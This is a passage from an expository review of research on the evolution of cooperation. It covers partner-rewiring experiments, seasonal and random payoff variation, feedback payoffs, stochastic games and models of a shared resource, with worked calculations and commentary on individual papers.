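Some models have a critical speed of rewiring below which cooperators die out. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis seemed to have found one in people, since cooperation failed when 10 per cent of pairs could be connected or disconnected in each round and persisted when 30 per cent could. Wang and colleagues tested many more speeds and found no threshold. The first few opportunities to change partners had the largest effect, and further ones added less and less. One change per player every three rounds was enough to raise cooperation significantly.

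In the earlier experiment, twenty people formed 190 pairs, so 10 per cent of pairs meant 19 decisions per round, or nearly one per person. Wang's players needed about a third as many, probably because they could pick the person they wanted to add or drop. In the earlier experiment the computer picked the pair, often two people with no link, so a cooperator who wanted to leave a particular defector might wait many rounds for the chance. Wang and colleagues also attribute the difference to the need for mutual consent.

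Another difference is experience. Only 108 people filled the 2,256 places in Wang's 94 games, so the average participant played about 21 times. Wang and colleagues randomized the order of the conditions and adjusted their statistics for the number of games each person had played, but experienced players may still behave differently from newcomers.

Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, avoided this by letting each of 1,529 people play only once. Groups of about 17 people played 15 rounds, with the same payoffs and the same kind of link decision as in the experiment with four conditions. The study tested nine speeds of network change, from none to a decision about every pair in every round, with ten groups at each speed. About 65 per cent of players cooperated at first. Cooperation held up better when 70 per cent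 of pairs came up for a decision each round than at lower or higher speeds.

When links changed slowly, people wanted as many links as they could get and accepted defectors, and cooperators ended up with more and more defecting partners. At the highest speed, defectors kept restoring links that cooperators had cut. One randomly chosen member of every pair decided about the link in each round, so a defector whom a cooperator had just dropped had an even chance of restoring the link in the next round. Cooperators cut links to defectors faster than defectors could make new ones only at speeds of 70 to 90 per cent.

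Cooperation also falls when rewiring is very fast in the model by Feng Fu and colleagues, but for a different reason. In the model, fast rewiring does harm by separating cooperators from defectors, whereas in the experiment defectors kept reconnecting with cooperators. Requiring both players to agree to a new link would have prevented this, which may be why Wang's players did not cooperate less when they could make more changes. Shirado and colleagues expect that their results would have been different if links had required mutual consent.

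Cooperation at the 30 per cent speed declined visibly in this experiment, although it had held in the earlier one with the same payoffs. The earlier games lasted five rounds on average and these lasted 15, so cooperation may have seemed stable in the earlier experiment partly because the games ended before a decline became clear.

Shirado and colleagues also estimated that a cooperator becomes more likely than not to defect when fewer than about 42 per cent of their partners cooperate, but a defector becomes more likely than not to cooperate only when more than 86 per cent do. When half of the partners cooperate, they estimated a 40 per cent chance that a cooperator switches and a 29 per cent chance that a defector does. On a fixed network this asymmetry lowers cooperation. Changing partners helps by raising the share of cooperators among a cooperator's partners.

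### Reputation and separate choices

People who choose their partners usually know something about how those partners have behaved, so it is hard to tell whether cooperation rises because people can leave or because others know how they have behaved. Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018), in *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, tested these two explanations separately with 2,675 participants. They used clustered and random networks, with fixed or changeable links, and varied how much people knew about each other's past choices. Reputation affected people's choice of partners, but the level of cooperation depended only on whether links could change. Clustering in the starting network predicted cooperation only when links were fixed.

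BIFI, a research institute at the University of Zaragoza, reached the opposite conclusion from its own experiments with a repeated prisoner's dilemma on changing networks, reporting in *Dynamic Networks & Reputation* that reputation fosters cooperation. By contrast, in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016) had 156 people play repeated two-person games in groups of six. Some saw only the results of their own games and others saw every result in the group, but the extra information did not raise cooperation. However, participants could not choose their partners, so they could do little in response to a partner's reputation except defect. The disagreement over changing networks remains open, but the 2018 experiment is the more direct test because it varied reputation and link changes independently.

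Melamed, Harrell and Simpson also found that when participants could cooperate with one partner and defect against another, cooperation was as high on fixed networks as on changing ones. In most experiments, players must treat all partners alike, so a cooperator can punish a defector only by also hurting partners who cooperate. With separate choices, a player can withhold help from the defector alone, which has much the same effect as cutting the link. Some of the advantage of changing networks may therefore come from making players choose one action for all partners. Yet in the 2011 experiment by Fehl and colleagues, participants played an independent game with each partner and still cooperated more when they could break links.

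The kind of people on the network may also matter. Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, sorted participants into egoists and prosocial people, who give weight to what others earn. They then built networks of egoists, prosocial people or an even mixture of the two, to test whether changing partners helps because egoists cooperate to keep good partners or because prosocial people attract and keep each other. They concluded that prosocial players change how the network develops and raise cooperation. *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions* (2026) relates how long people take to make a choice in a public goods game on a network to whether they later cooperate and change links.

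### Costly information and movement

Partner choice works only if people can tell cooperators from defectors. In most experiments the computer gives them this information for free. *Know Thy Neighbor* (2014) finds that making people pay for it can lower cooperation on a changing network.

People can also change neighbours by moving, but this does not seem to help cooperation. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015), people played the prisoner's dilemma on a grid with empty sites they could move into, and movement had no noticeable effect. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, because the cooperators at the edges stopped tolerating defectors.

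A person who moves away from a defector can also lose cooperating neighbours, and cannot stop the defector from following. People who can cut links can drop a defector without losing their cooperating neighbours, and people whose new links need mutual consent can refuse to link with the defector again.

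## Payoffs that change regardless of behaviour

Outside forces such as the weather can change the payoffs of cooperation, regardless of what the players do. Pi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations*, give the example of the corn market, which favours buyers after the summer harvest and sellers in winter. In a well-mixed population, such variation usually helps cooperators no more than constant payoffs with the same average. On a network, the outcome can also depend on how fast the payoffs change.

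### Why the average usually decides

Let a be the average payoff of cooperators minus that of defectors, and x the share of cooperators. Under the replicator equation, dx/dt = a·x(1 − x). Dividing both sides by x(1 − x) gives the rate of change of the log-odds of cooperation:

d/dt ln[x/(1 − x)] = a.

If a does not depend on x, the change in the log-odds is the sum of a over time, so only the average of a matters in the long run. This holds in the donation game, where a is always −c.

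Suppose that a, the cooperators' advantage over defectors, is −1 for three periods (the bad season) and +2 for the next two (the good season), and that this cycle repeats. The average is (−3 + 4)/5 = +0.2 per period. If cooperators start at 50 per cent of the population, they fall to about 5 per cent by the end of the first bad season and rise to 73 per cent by the end of the good one. After five cycles they make up more than 99 per cent. A constant advantage of 0.2 would have produced the same shares at the end of every cycle. If the average were negative, cooperators would die out, however large their advantage in the good season.

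The sum is this simple only if strategies grow continuously and in proportion to payoffs. If generations are separate, each one instead multiplies the odds by a growth factor. Allahverdyan, Babajanyan and Hu (2019) explain this for growth in general in *Polymorphism in rapidly-changing cyclic environment*. Factors of 0.5 and 1.6 average 1.05, but together they multiply the odds by 0.8, so cooperators decline.

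With noisy imitation, the log-odds also accumulate differently, adding up tanh(a/2K) instead of a. When the noise K is low, this term is close to +1 or −1 whatever the size of a, so the outcome depends on how long cooperators are ahead and hardly at all on how far. In the example, cooperators are behind for three periods out of five and die out if K is below about 0.76.

### Payoffs that vary out of step

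In most versions of the dilemma, the defectors' lead depends on how many defectors there are. If d is their share, the lead is

(1 − d)(T − R) + d(P − S).

Allahverdyan and colleagues showed that cooperators can then survive a game that is a prisoner's dilemma on average, provided that the two gaps T − R and P − S vary out of step. In one of their examples, T − R is 0.1 − sin t and P − S is 0.1 − sin t − cos t. Both gaps average 0.1, and the defectors' lead works out as

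0.1 − sin t − d cos t.

The term −sin t makes defectors most common around the time when cos t is highest, which is when the last term lowers their lead most. Averaged over a cycle, their lead is therefore about 0.1 − 0.5d(1 − d) instead of 0.1, and it is negative when defectors make up between 28 and 72 per cent of the population. A population that started with 80 per cent defectors settled into a cycle in which they averaged 32 per cent. This was possible because the first part of the payoff cycle favoured cooperators. When the payoff cycle started in the opposite phase, the same population ended with only defectors.

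The effect disappears if only one payoff varies, if all payoffs vary in step, or if they change so fast that the population hardly responds within a cycle. It also requires times when the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, since otherwise defectors always do better than cooperators. Babajanyan, Lin and Cheong (2020), in *Cooperate or Not Cooperate in Predictable but Periodically Varying Situations*, reached similar conclusions for two populations that play against each other. Cooperators survived in both populations from some starting points, but universal defection remained stable. In one example, cooperators died out even though they began as 90 per cent of one population and 80 per cent of the other.

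Ahmed and Safan (2013), in *On evolutionary games with periodic payoffs*, reported a stronger effect from varying a single payoff. In their model S is 0 and two defectors each earn P₀ − P₁ cos t, where P₁ is larger than P₀, so mutual defection sometimes gives both players a negative payoff. They solved the replicator equation numerically and found that cooperation took over if more than 60 per cent of players cooperated at the start, and that defection took over otherwise.

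Their equation contradicts this result if T is greater than R and P₀ is positive, as in a game that is a prisoner's dilemma on average. Let y = x/(1 − x) be the odds of cooperation. The equation then becomes

d(y + ln y)/dt = −(T − R)y − P₀ + P₁ cos t.

The cosine integrates to zero over a full cycle, and the other two terms are always negative. So y + ln y falls by at least 2πP₀ in every cycle, and cooperators die out from any starting point. With P₀ = 0.1 and 60 per cent cooperators initially, fewer than 1.3 per cent remain after ten cycles. Ahmed and Safan do not state their parameter values, and their calculation may have stopped before the decline became visible.

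The average can also mislead if a bad season can wipe out the whole population. In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas*, Gokhale and Hauert (2016) let the population in a well-mixed public goods model grow or shrink with its payoffs. When the factor that multiplies contributions is constant, it must be at least 2.8 for cooperators and defectors to coexist stably. When it swung quickly between 1.5 and 7.5, they coexisted, as they do at its constant average of 4.5. When it swung slowly, it stayed too low for too long and the population died out.

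### Seasons on a network

Averages also decide the outcome on a network if the game affects fitness only slightly. Pi and colleagues studied regular networks under death–birth updating, where the game on each link switches at random times. With payoffs scaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, a single cooperator is more likely to take over than a single defector if

average of (T − R) + (P − S) < 2/(k − 1),

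where the average runs over the time spent in each game. If there is only one game and it is a donation game, this is the rule b/c > k.

With four neighbours, the limit on the total of the two gaps is 0.67. A donation game with b/c = 3 has gaps of 0.5 each, and their total of 1 is above the limit. If players spend half their time in a game with b/c = 11, whose gaps total 0.2, the average total falls to 0.6 and cooperation succeeds. Only the average duration of each game matters. In simulations on small lattices, the thresholds agreed fairly well with this formula for both uniformly and exponentially distributed durations.

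The speed of the changes matters when payoffs strongly affect copying, because strategies can then spread far within one season. Szolnoki and Perc (2019), in *Seasonal payoff variations and the evolution of cooperation in social dilemmas*, simulated seasonal payoff changes on a square lattice with four neighbours per player, using noisy imitation (K = 0.1) and fixed payoffs R = 1 and P = 0. The whole population switched between two pairs of values for T and S every τ steps.

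One of the two games was usually a harmony game, in which cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. The other was a snowdrift game, a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff (R > T), but defecting is the better reply to a defector (P > S).

| Alternating games | Effect of longer seasons on cooperation |
|---|---|
| Harmony (T = 0.9, S = 0.1) and snowdrift (T = 2, S = 0.5) | Higher |
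| Harmony (T = 0.9, S = 0.1) and stag hunt (T = 0.92, S = −0.5) | Lower |
| Two snowdrift games (T = 1.3, S = 0.7 and T = 1.7, S = 0.3) | Almost none |

Switching between harmony and the prisoner's dilemma gave the same pattern as the stag hunt. The two snowdrift games produced cooperation levels of 0.574 and 0.083 on their own, and alternating between them gave roughly the mean, 0.33, at nearly every season length.

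The snowdrift and harmony games produce different patterns, which take different amounts of time to form. In the snowdrift game a player does best by doing the opposite of its neighbours, so a mixed pattern resembling a checkerboard appears within a few steps. In the harmony game, clusters of cooperators grow much more slowly. Each snowdrift season quickly breaks up the clusters from the previous harmony season, so cooperators benefit from harmony only if it lasts long enough for the clusters to regrow.

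Lone defectors slow the recovery of cooperation. In the harmony season, a lone defector among cooperators earns 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 and each of its neighbours earns 3.1, so a neighbour is likely to copy it. The two defectors then earn 2.7 each, and one of them soon switches back. A lone defector can therefore move through a cluster for a long time without spreading or disappearing.

In the stag hunt season, such leftover defectors do spread. A lone defector earns 3.68 and its neighbours 2.5. After one neighbour has copied it, the two defectors still earn 2.76 each, more than the cooperators around them. A cluster of cooperators can therefore break up from the inside as well as at its edges. In the harmony season, a lone cooperator among defectors earns 0.4, less than its neighbours' 0.9, so cooperators can gain ground only at the edges of clusters.

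Defectors gain more in the season that favours them than cooperators win back in theirs. When Szolnoki and Perc started with a strip of cooperators and used seasons of 100 steps, the strip narrowed with each full cycle. Very short seasons help cooperators because neither strategy has time to advance far before the payoffs change again.

When the second game was a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, cooperators did worse on a random regular graph with the same number of neighbours, where compact clusters seldom form. The network made little difference with snowdrift games, because the mixed pattern of cooperators and defectors does not need large clusters.

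Szolnoki and Perc started their runs with large blocks of cooperators and defectors so that neither strategy could die out in the first season. In a small population, a long bad season could eliminate the cooperators for good.

### Random fluctuations

Payoffs can also fluctuate randomly, separately for each player or interaction. *Noise-guided evolution within cyclical interactions* explains why a moderate amount of such noise helps cooperators on a lattice. The 2007 paper uses a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1 + r and S = −r, where r is much smaller than 1. Defecting earns a player only r more than cooperating, while two cooperators each earn 1 more than two defectors.

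For r = 0.02, suppose that every payoff receives its own normally distributed disturbance. The chance that two payoffs change places depends on the size of the disturbance:

| Standard deviation | Chance that R exceeds T | Chance that P exceeds R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 36% |

A moderate disturbance to payoffs hides the small gain from defecting but not the large gain from mutual cooperation, as moderate noise in imitation does. A very large disturbance hides both gains.

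Payoff fluctuations can promote cooperation even when they are not random. In *Chaos promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2006), the payoffs follow chaotic equations, which are deterministic but irregular. Variations of a suitable size promoted cooperation over a wide range of payoffs at which only defectors would otherwise survive.

The noise K in imitation can represent payoff fluctuations. Suppose a player always copies a neighbour who seems to earn more, but each payoff comparison includes a new random error. If the errors follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution, the player copies with exactly the same probability as under the noisy imitation rule. The best noise level on the square lattice, K = 0.32, corresponds to errors in the payoff difference with a standard deviation of 0.58.

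*Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas* (2009) lists payoff fluctuations among the causes of uncertainty in copying. Payoff fluctuations should therefore not help cooperation on the kagome lattice, where imitation noise only makes cooperation harder to sustain.

### Payoffs that differ from place to place

Payoffs can differ between sites as well as over time. Fort (2007), in *On Evolutionary Spatial Heterogeneous Games*, gave each site of a square lattice its own temptation, drawn at random from a range. Players had four neighbours and copied the one who earned most. About half the players cooperated when temptations ranged from 1 to 2, about two-thirds when they ranged from 0 to 2, and about a third when they ranged from 0 to 2.5.

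Fort compares these levels with lattices on which everyone has the highest temptation in the range. This exaggerates the benefit of variety, because a range from 0 to 2 averages only 1, and half of the players would gain nothing by defecting against a cooperator. The range from 1 to 2 is a fairer test. It averages 1.5, and cooperators are a minority on a lattice where everyone has that temptation, so differences between sites do seem to help.

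In a second version, players copied their best neighbour's temptation along with its strategy. Cooperation was generally lower than when each site's temptation was fixed, because high temptations spread with the defectors who profited from them. With a range from 0 to 2, the average temptation rose from 1 to 1.42, and in one run with 10,000 players only 548 patches of equal temptation remained. All the players who still had temptations below 1 were cooperators, since a defector with such a low temptation earns too little for others to copy it. But raising the top of the range above 1.5 increased cooperation over part of the range, which Fort had not expected.

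The arrangement of rich and poor sites also matters. *Predicting success of cooperators across arbitrary heterogeneous environmental landscapes* (Kargaran, Kaveh and Chatterjee, 2026) uses a donation game in which cooperators give larger benefits on rich sites than on poor ones. Half of the sites were rich, and selection was weak. In the most extreme case, cooperators on poor sites gave no benefit. Separating rich and poor sites into two large regions then raised a single cooperator's chance of taking over by about 8 per cent on a ring and 4 per cent on a square lattice, compared with a uniform environment. Alternating them like a checkerboard lowered it by about 5 per cent. One likely reason is that a cooperator's copies usually settle next to it, so in a rich region they also give and receive large benefits.

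The arrangement hardly changed the critical b/c, which depended on the average benefit, much as it depends on the average game when payoffs change over time. The arrangement had a much larger effect on how long cooperators took to win. Kargaran and colleagues also started populations with 10 per cent cooperators and followed the runs in which cooperation survived. On checkerboards, cooperators took over quickly once b/c was above the threshold. On a ring divided into a rich and a poor region, they could remain stuck at about half of the population, even when the average benefit was 8 to 16 times the cost.

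## Payoffs that respond to behaviour

Feedback payoffs change in response to what the players do, so defecting now can lower payoffs later. Herders who put too many animals on a common pasture, for example, find less grass there the next year. A dry season, by contrast, lowers everyone's payoffs regardless of what they did. Feedback does not automatically favour cooperators. If the whole population shares the loss, a defector still earns more than the cooperators around it, and imitation still spreads defection. The effect of feedback therefore depends largely on whether the loss falls on the defector and its partners or on everyone.

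### Punishment that grows with defection

In 2002 Tomochi and Kono put feedback payoffs into the prisoner's dilemma on a lattice. Mittal and Agarwal (2005), in *Games With Dynamic Payoffs*, explain the idea as a society that punishes defection more heavily as it spreads. The temptation T stays at 1 and the sucker's payoff S at 0. After every round, the payoff for mutual defection (P) and the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) shift according to the share of defectors in the whole population:

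new P = P − α·g(share of defectors − tolerance limit)

new R = R + α′·g(share of defectors − tolerance limit)

α and α′ set the size of the steps, and g is a function. If the number of defectors is above the limit, the payoff for mutual defection (P) falls and the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) rises. If it is below the limit, the reverse happens. P always stays below R.

Mittal and Agarwal simulated the rule with a million players, each of whom had eight neighbours and copied the highest earner among themselves and those neighbours. Half the players cooperated at first. The tolerance limit was 0.5, g left its input unchanged, and both step sizes were 0.01. Cooperators died out when R started below a threshold, which rose from about 0.5 when P started near zero to about 0.7 when P started at 0.5. When R started above the threshold, the cooperation level settled around 50 per cent, with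 individual runs between 35 and 65 per cent.

The feedback seems to rescue cooperators by changing the payoffs at the edges of their clusters. On a straight border, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5R, while the defector facing it has three and earns 3 + 5P. With P = 0.1 and R = 0.65, the defector earns 3.5 and the cooperator 3.25. If 90 per cent of the population defects, P falls by 0.004 and R rises by 0.004 each round. After ten rounds, the cooperator earns 3.45 and the defector 3.3, so any cluster that has lasted that long can start to grow.

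If no cluster lasts that long, R keeps rising after the last cooperator has gone, but defectors have no cooperator to copy. Mittal and Agarwal note that larger or smaller steps would shift the threshold.

The 50 per cent level probably comes from the chosen tolerance limit. P and R stop changing only when the share of defectors equals that limit, so a stricter limit should lead to more cooperation, provided cooperators survive the first rounds.

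Feedback payoffs also work only if players pay attention to payoffs. When Mittal and Agarwal had players adopt whatever most of their neighbours had done, P and R had no effect. Cooperation disappeared if fewer than half the players cooperated at first and stayed fairly high if more than half did.

In this model each defector adds almost nothing to the population's total, so its choice hardly affects the payoffs it will face. Punishment can also respond to local behaviour, as in *Self-organization of punishment in structured populations* (2012), where players on a square lattice play a public goods game. All players start as either defectors or cooperators who don't punish, but cooperators may begin to punish defectors where defection is spreading. The model builds on the observation that people punish more readily and more severely when antisocial behaviour increases, as when governments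 tighten security after a terrorist attack.

### Two games and repeated play

Feedback can deter an individual defector if the same players meet again and remember what happened. *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues, 2018) combined repeated play with changing payoffs. In a stochastic game, the players' moves in one round help determine which game they play in the next. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953. According to Harvard Gazette's *Game-changing game changes* (2018), the link to evolution began when the computer scientist Krishnendu Chatterjee mentioned them to Martin Nowak during a visit to Harvard in 2008.

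In the main example, two players meet for many rounds and play one of two donation games in each round. Cooperating costs 1 in both games and gives the partner a benefit of 2 in the richer game and 1.2 in the poorer one. The players are in the richer game only if both cooperated in the previous round, so a single defection moves them to the poorer game.

Unlike the players in most network models, these players remember the last round. The important strategy is win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player cooperates if both players did the same thing in that round and defects otherwise. Two players who use it cooperate in every round. If one of them defects once, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation.

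Suppose your partner uses win-stay, lose-shift. If you also cooperate every round, you earn the benefit minus the cost each time. If you defect every round, your partner alternates between cooperating and defecting, so you collect the benefit every second round and nothing in between. The average payoffs per round are:

| Games played | Cooperating every round | Defecting every round |
|---|---|---|
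| Richer game only | 1 | 1 |
| Poorer game only | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Richer game only after mutual cooperation | 1 | 0.6 |

Defecting gives the same payoff as cooperating if only the richer game is played, and three times the payoff if only the poorer game is played. With feedback, cooperators get the richer game's payoff and defectors get the poorer game's, so cooperating is clearly better.

A player might also defect just once. It then earns 2 in that round, nothing in the next round, when both defect, and 0.2 in the third, when both cooperate in the poorer game. After that, the richer game returns. The three rounds bring 2.2, compared with 3 for cooperating throughout. Writing b₁ and b₂ for the two benefits, the same comparison gives the general condition

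3(b₁ − c) ≥ b₁ + 0 + (b₂ − c), or 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c.

If the game never changes, the condition is b ≥ 2c. With 2c = 2, the richer game alone only just meets this condition and the poorer game fails it. With both games, 2b₁ − b₂ is 2.8, well above 2c.

Hilbe and colleagues then simulated populations in which new strategies appeared at random and successful ones spread by imitation. The populations cooperated little in either game alone, but soon cooperated almost fully when the games were combined. The same happened in a four-player public goods game when the pool grew by a factor of 1.6 after everyone cooperated and 1.2 otherwise.

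Changing payoffs do not sustain cooperation without repeated encounters. If players meet only once and the whole population shares one environment, a defector avoids the cooperation cost of 1 whichever game is current. Hilbe and colleagues therefore conclude that environmental feedback cannot sustain cooperation when cooperators are at a disadvantage in every environment.

### Which changes matter, and how fast

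With two games, there are eight fixed rules for choosing the next game based on how many players just cooperated. Hilbe and colleagues simulated all eight. Players spent more time in the richer game under six of the rules, but they cooperated under only two. Those two rules lead to the richer game after mutual cooperation and to the poorer one after mutual defection. The choice of game after a single defection makes no difference, because players using win-stay, lose-shift then both defect and earn nothing in either game.

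Access to good payoffs is not enough to sustain cooperation. If players also return to the richer game after mutual defection, they enjoy high benefits without having to cooperate.

In another set of simulations, four players shared a public good with five possible growth factors, from 1.6 when all cooperated down to 1, at which contributions produce no gain. Cooperation was highest when one defection was enough to bring the factor straight down:

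| Effect of defection on the public good | Cooperation level |
|---|---|
| Immediate drop to the lowest factor | 0.90 |
| Gradual decline with more defectors | 0.77 |
| Delayed decline | 0.68 |
| No effect, factor always high | 0.15 |

Whatever the players did, the factor was at least as high in the last version as in any other, but cooperation was by far the lowest in that version.

In a version with benefits of 1.9 and 1.4, mutual cooperation in the poorer game restored the richer one only with some probability, and average payoffs were highest when that probability was intermediate. If recovery is too likely, the poorer game is a weak deterrent to defection. If it is too unlikely, one mistake keeps two willing cooperators in the poorer game for a long time.

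Defection can also suspend the game for a while, and neither player earns anything during this timeout. Hilbe and colleagues found that always cooperating can then be stable, which it never is in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. The lost earnings deter defection, so the partner doesn't have to defect in return.

Players may not always know the state of their environment. Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, compared players who do and do not know the current state. In some games cooperation depends on this knowledge, while in others players cooperate most without it.

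### Game transitions on networks

Players without memory can also benefit from feedback if each partnership has its own game. In *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions*, Su, McAvoy and colleagues (2019) gave every link on a network one of two donation games, with benefits b₁ > b₂. Two partners who both cooperate play the b₁ game next time, and any other outcome leads to the b₂ game. As in the basic model, each player always cooperates or always defects, and a defector now lowers the benefit only in its own partnerships.

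On a network where everyone has k partners, under death–birth updating and weak selection, a single cooperator is more likely to take over than a single defector if

b₁/c > k − [(k − 1)/2] × (b₁ − b₂)/c.

If the two benefits are equal, the condition reduces to the familiar rule b/c > k. With 100 partners per player, c = 1 and benefits that differ by 1, the threshold falls from 100 to 100 − 49.5 = 50.5. With four partners and a difference of 0.9, it falls from 4 to 2.65, so benefits of 2.7 and 1.8 are enough for cooperation, although each alone would be well below the threshold of 4. Simulations with 500 players agreed well with the formula.

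The formula follows from the general version of b/c > k that Rand and colleagues used to compare experiments. Only one player can change strategy per time step, so almost every link has settled into the game that fits its two players. Two cooperators earn b₁ − c each, a defector earns b₂ from a cooperator, and the other payoffs are −c and 0. The population therefore behaves as if it played one game with these payoffs, much as it plays a rescaled game when links change quickly. Putting them into the general rule gives

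(b₁ + b₂) / (2c − (b₁ − b₂)) > k,

which is another way of writing the condition above. The denominator is the total a player gains by defecting, once against a cooperator and once against a defector. In the example with 100 partners, the difference of 1 between the benefits halves this total from 2 to 1, and so roughly halves the benefit that cooperators need.

Su and colleagues stress that slight differences between the games can have large effects. The difference between b₁ and b₂ is small relative to benefits of around 50, but it equals the cost of cooperating, c. A defector therefore earns the same from a cooperator (b₂) as a cooperator would in its place (b₁ − c). Defecting against a cooperator no longer brings a gain, which explains why the threshold falls so far.

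Many real networks are dense enough for changing payoffs to matter. Su and colleagues cite contact records from a French high school where students had 36 contacts on average. Under the ordinary rule, cooperation there requires a benefit 36 times the cost. If the benefits in the two games differ by an amount equal to the cost, the requirement falls to 18.5 times the cost.

The direction of the transitions is decisive. With k = 100, c = 1 and benefits that differ by 1, the thresholds for b₁/c are:

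| Game after mutual cooperation | Game after one player defects | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Richer | Poorer | 50.5 |
| Richer | Richer | 100 |
| Poorer | Poorer | 101 |
| Poorer | Richer | 150.5 |

On the network, the game that follows mutual defection is almost irrelevant, because two defectors earn nothing from each other in either game. The game that follows a single defection matters because a cooperator keeps cooperating with its defecting partner, so the game they play determines what the defector earns. In the repeated game of Hilbe and colleagues, the game after mutual defection was essential and the game after a single defection was irrelevant, because players with a memory respond to a defection by defecting themselves.

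Under birth–death updating, and under the noisy imitation rule with weak selection, a fixed network gives cooperators no help, however large the benefit. Game transitions do help, provided that

b₁ − b₂ > 2c.

This condition does not contain k. Feedback alone sustains cooperation here, because once b₁ − c is larger than b₂, cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The condition also depends on the difference between the benefits rather than their sizes, so at the same cost of 1, cooperation does better with benefits of 4 and 1.5 than with benefits of 50 and 49.

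Su and colleagues found similar advantages on random and scale-free networks. If only some randomly chosen links update their game at each step, the same type of formula applies with adjusted probabilities.

All of this assumes that players copy neighbours who earn more. In the lattice experiments by Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and others, people responded mainly to how many neighbours had cooperated and to their own last choice. The strategies with memory that Hilbe and colleagues studied may be a better model of this behaviour, because those strategies also respond to past choices.

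### A shared resource that wears out and recovers

A population often shares one resource whose condition changes gradually. Joshua Weitz and colleagues modelled this in 2016 for a well-mixed population. The resource has a state n between 0 (depleted) and 1 (replete), and every payoff is a weighted average of its values in the two extreme states:

payoff = (1 − n) × payoff when depleted + n × payoff when replete.

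Cooperators restore the resource and defectors wear it down. If x is the share of cooperators, then

dn/dt = n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)],

where θ is the strength of restoration by a cooperator relative to the damage done by a defector. The resource improves if cooperators make up more than 1/(1 + θ) of the population. With θ = 2, that is one third. The share x itself follows the replicator equation.

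When the resource is abundant, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome depends on the payoffs when the resource is depleted, because scarcity sometimes makes cooperation worthwhile. Vaccination is somewhat similar, since skipping a vaccine is tempting while a disease is rare but much less so during an outbreak.

Take the replete payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so that a defector gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. With θ = 2, different depleted states lead to different outcomes:

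| Gain from cooperating with a cooperator when depleted | Gain from cooperating with a defector when depleted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | Cooperators die out and the resource collapses |
| −1 | 0.25 | The resource collapses with 20% still cooperating |
| 1 | 1 | Swings shrink, ending at 33% cooperators and n = 0.43 |
| 2 | 1 | Swings repeat at a constant size |
| 3 | 1 | Swings grow towards the extremes and never end |

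In the first row, defecting gives the higher payoff in both states, so the feedback does not sustain cooperation. Hilbe and colleagues had this case in mind. In the second row, cooperating gives the higher payoff only while few others cooperate. Cooperators and defectors then coexist, but there are too few cooperators to restore the resource.

In the last three rows, cooperating is the better choice whenever the resource is depleted, and the population goes through a cycle. Cooperators spread and the resource recovers, which makes defecting attractive again. Defectors then spread and wear the resource down. Whether the swings shrink depends on the four gains from switching strategy. Use subscript 0 for the depleted state and 1 for the replete one. The swings shrink if

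(R₀ − T₀)/(S₀ − P₀) < (T₁ − R₁)/(P₁ − S₁).

They repeat at a constant size if the two sides are equal and grow if the left side is larger. Neither θ nor the speed of the resource appears in the condition.

Weitz and colleagues called the growing swings an oscillating tragedy of the commons. The population spends longer and longer near full cooperation or full defection, with the resource almost full or almost exhausted. In a finite population, one strategy would probably die out by chance during one of these long phases, as happens in the growing swings of the loner game on random regular graphs. If the cooperators die out, the resource never recovers.

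In 2020 Andrew Tilman, Joshua Plotkin and Erol Akçay extended the analysis to resources that change without the players' help, including some that grow back, as fish stocks do, some that decay and some that have tipping points. They separated the incentives to lead a change of behaviour from the incentives to follow it. In the model above, the incentives to lead are S₀ − P₀, the gain to the first cooperator among defectors when the resource is depleted, and T₁ − R₁, the gain to the first defector among cooperators when it is replete. The incentives to follow are R₀ − T₀ and P₁ − S₁, the gains from making the same switches once nearly everyone else has. The swings shrink when the product of the two incentives to lead exceeds the product of the two incentives to follow. If the incentives to follow are much larger than the incentives to lead, each change starts late and then overshoots.

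Speed matters once a resource has dynamics of its own. Suppose that the state drifts towards a level set by current behaviour, as air quality might:

dn/dt = s(x − n).

With the payoffs in the last row of the table, the population now has a steady state with 58 per cent cooperators and n = 0.58, where it settles if s is above about 0.065. If the resource responds more slowly than that, players react to outdated conditions and the population keeps cycling, though the swings stop growing. Under the equation of Weitz and colleagues, the same payoffs produce growing swings however fast the resource responds.

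Law enforcement can change payoffs as a resource does. In *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (2025), the level of enforcement varies continuously, and as it changes, the same population can move between a prisoner's dilemma, a snowdrift game, a stag hunt and a harmony game. Depending on the balance between punishments and rewards, the population settles at full cooperation, full defection or partial cooperation, or cycles between high and low enforcement.

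### Players who choose their game

People can also change the rules they live under. *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win-win outcomes* (Frey and Atkisson, 2019) models this with the 144 games that arise when two players each rank four outcomes from worst to best. Two games are neighbours if they differ only by a swap of two adjacent ranks. The player who earned more in the first game has control, and the players move to a neighbouring game if that player prefers it. The process stops at a game that the player in control prefers to all its neighbours.

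A quarter of the 144 games are win-win games, in which both players rank the same outcome highest. Players who cared only about their own payoff and preferred games with a predictable result ended up in one of 54 games, half of them win-win. The games that gave these players their best outcome in a stable way often suited the other player as well.

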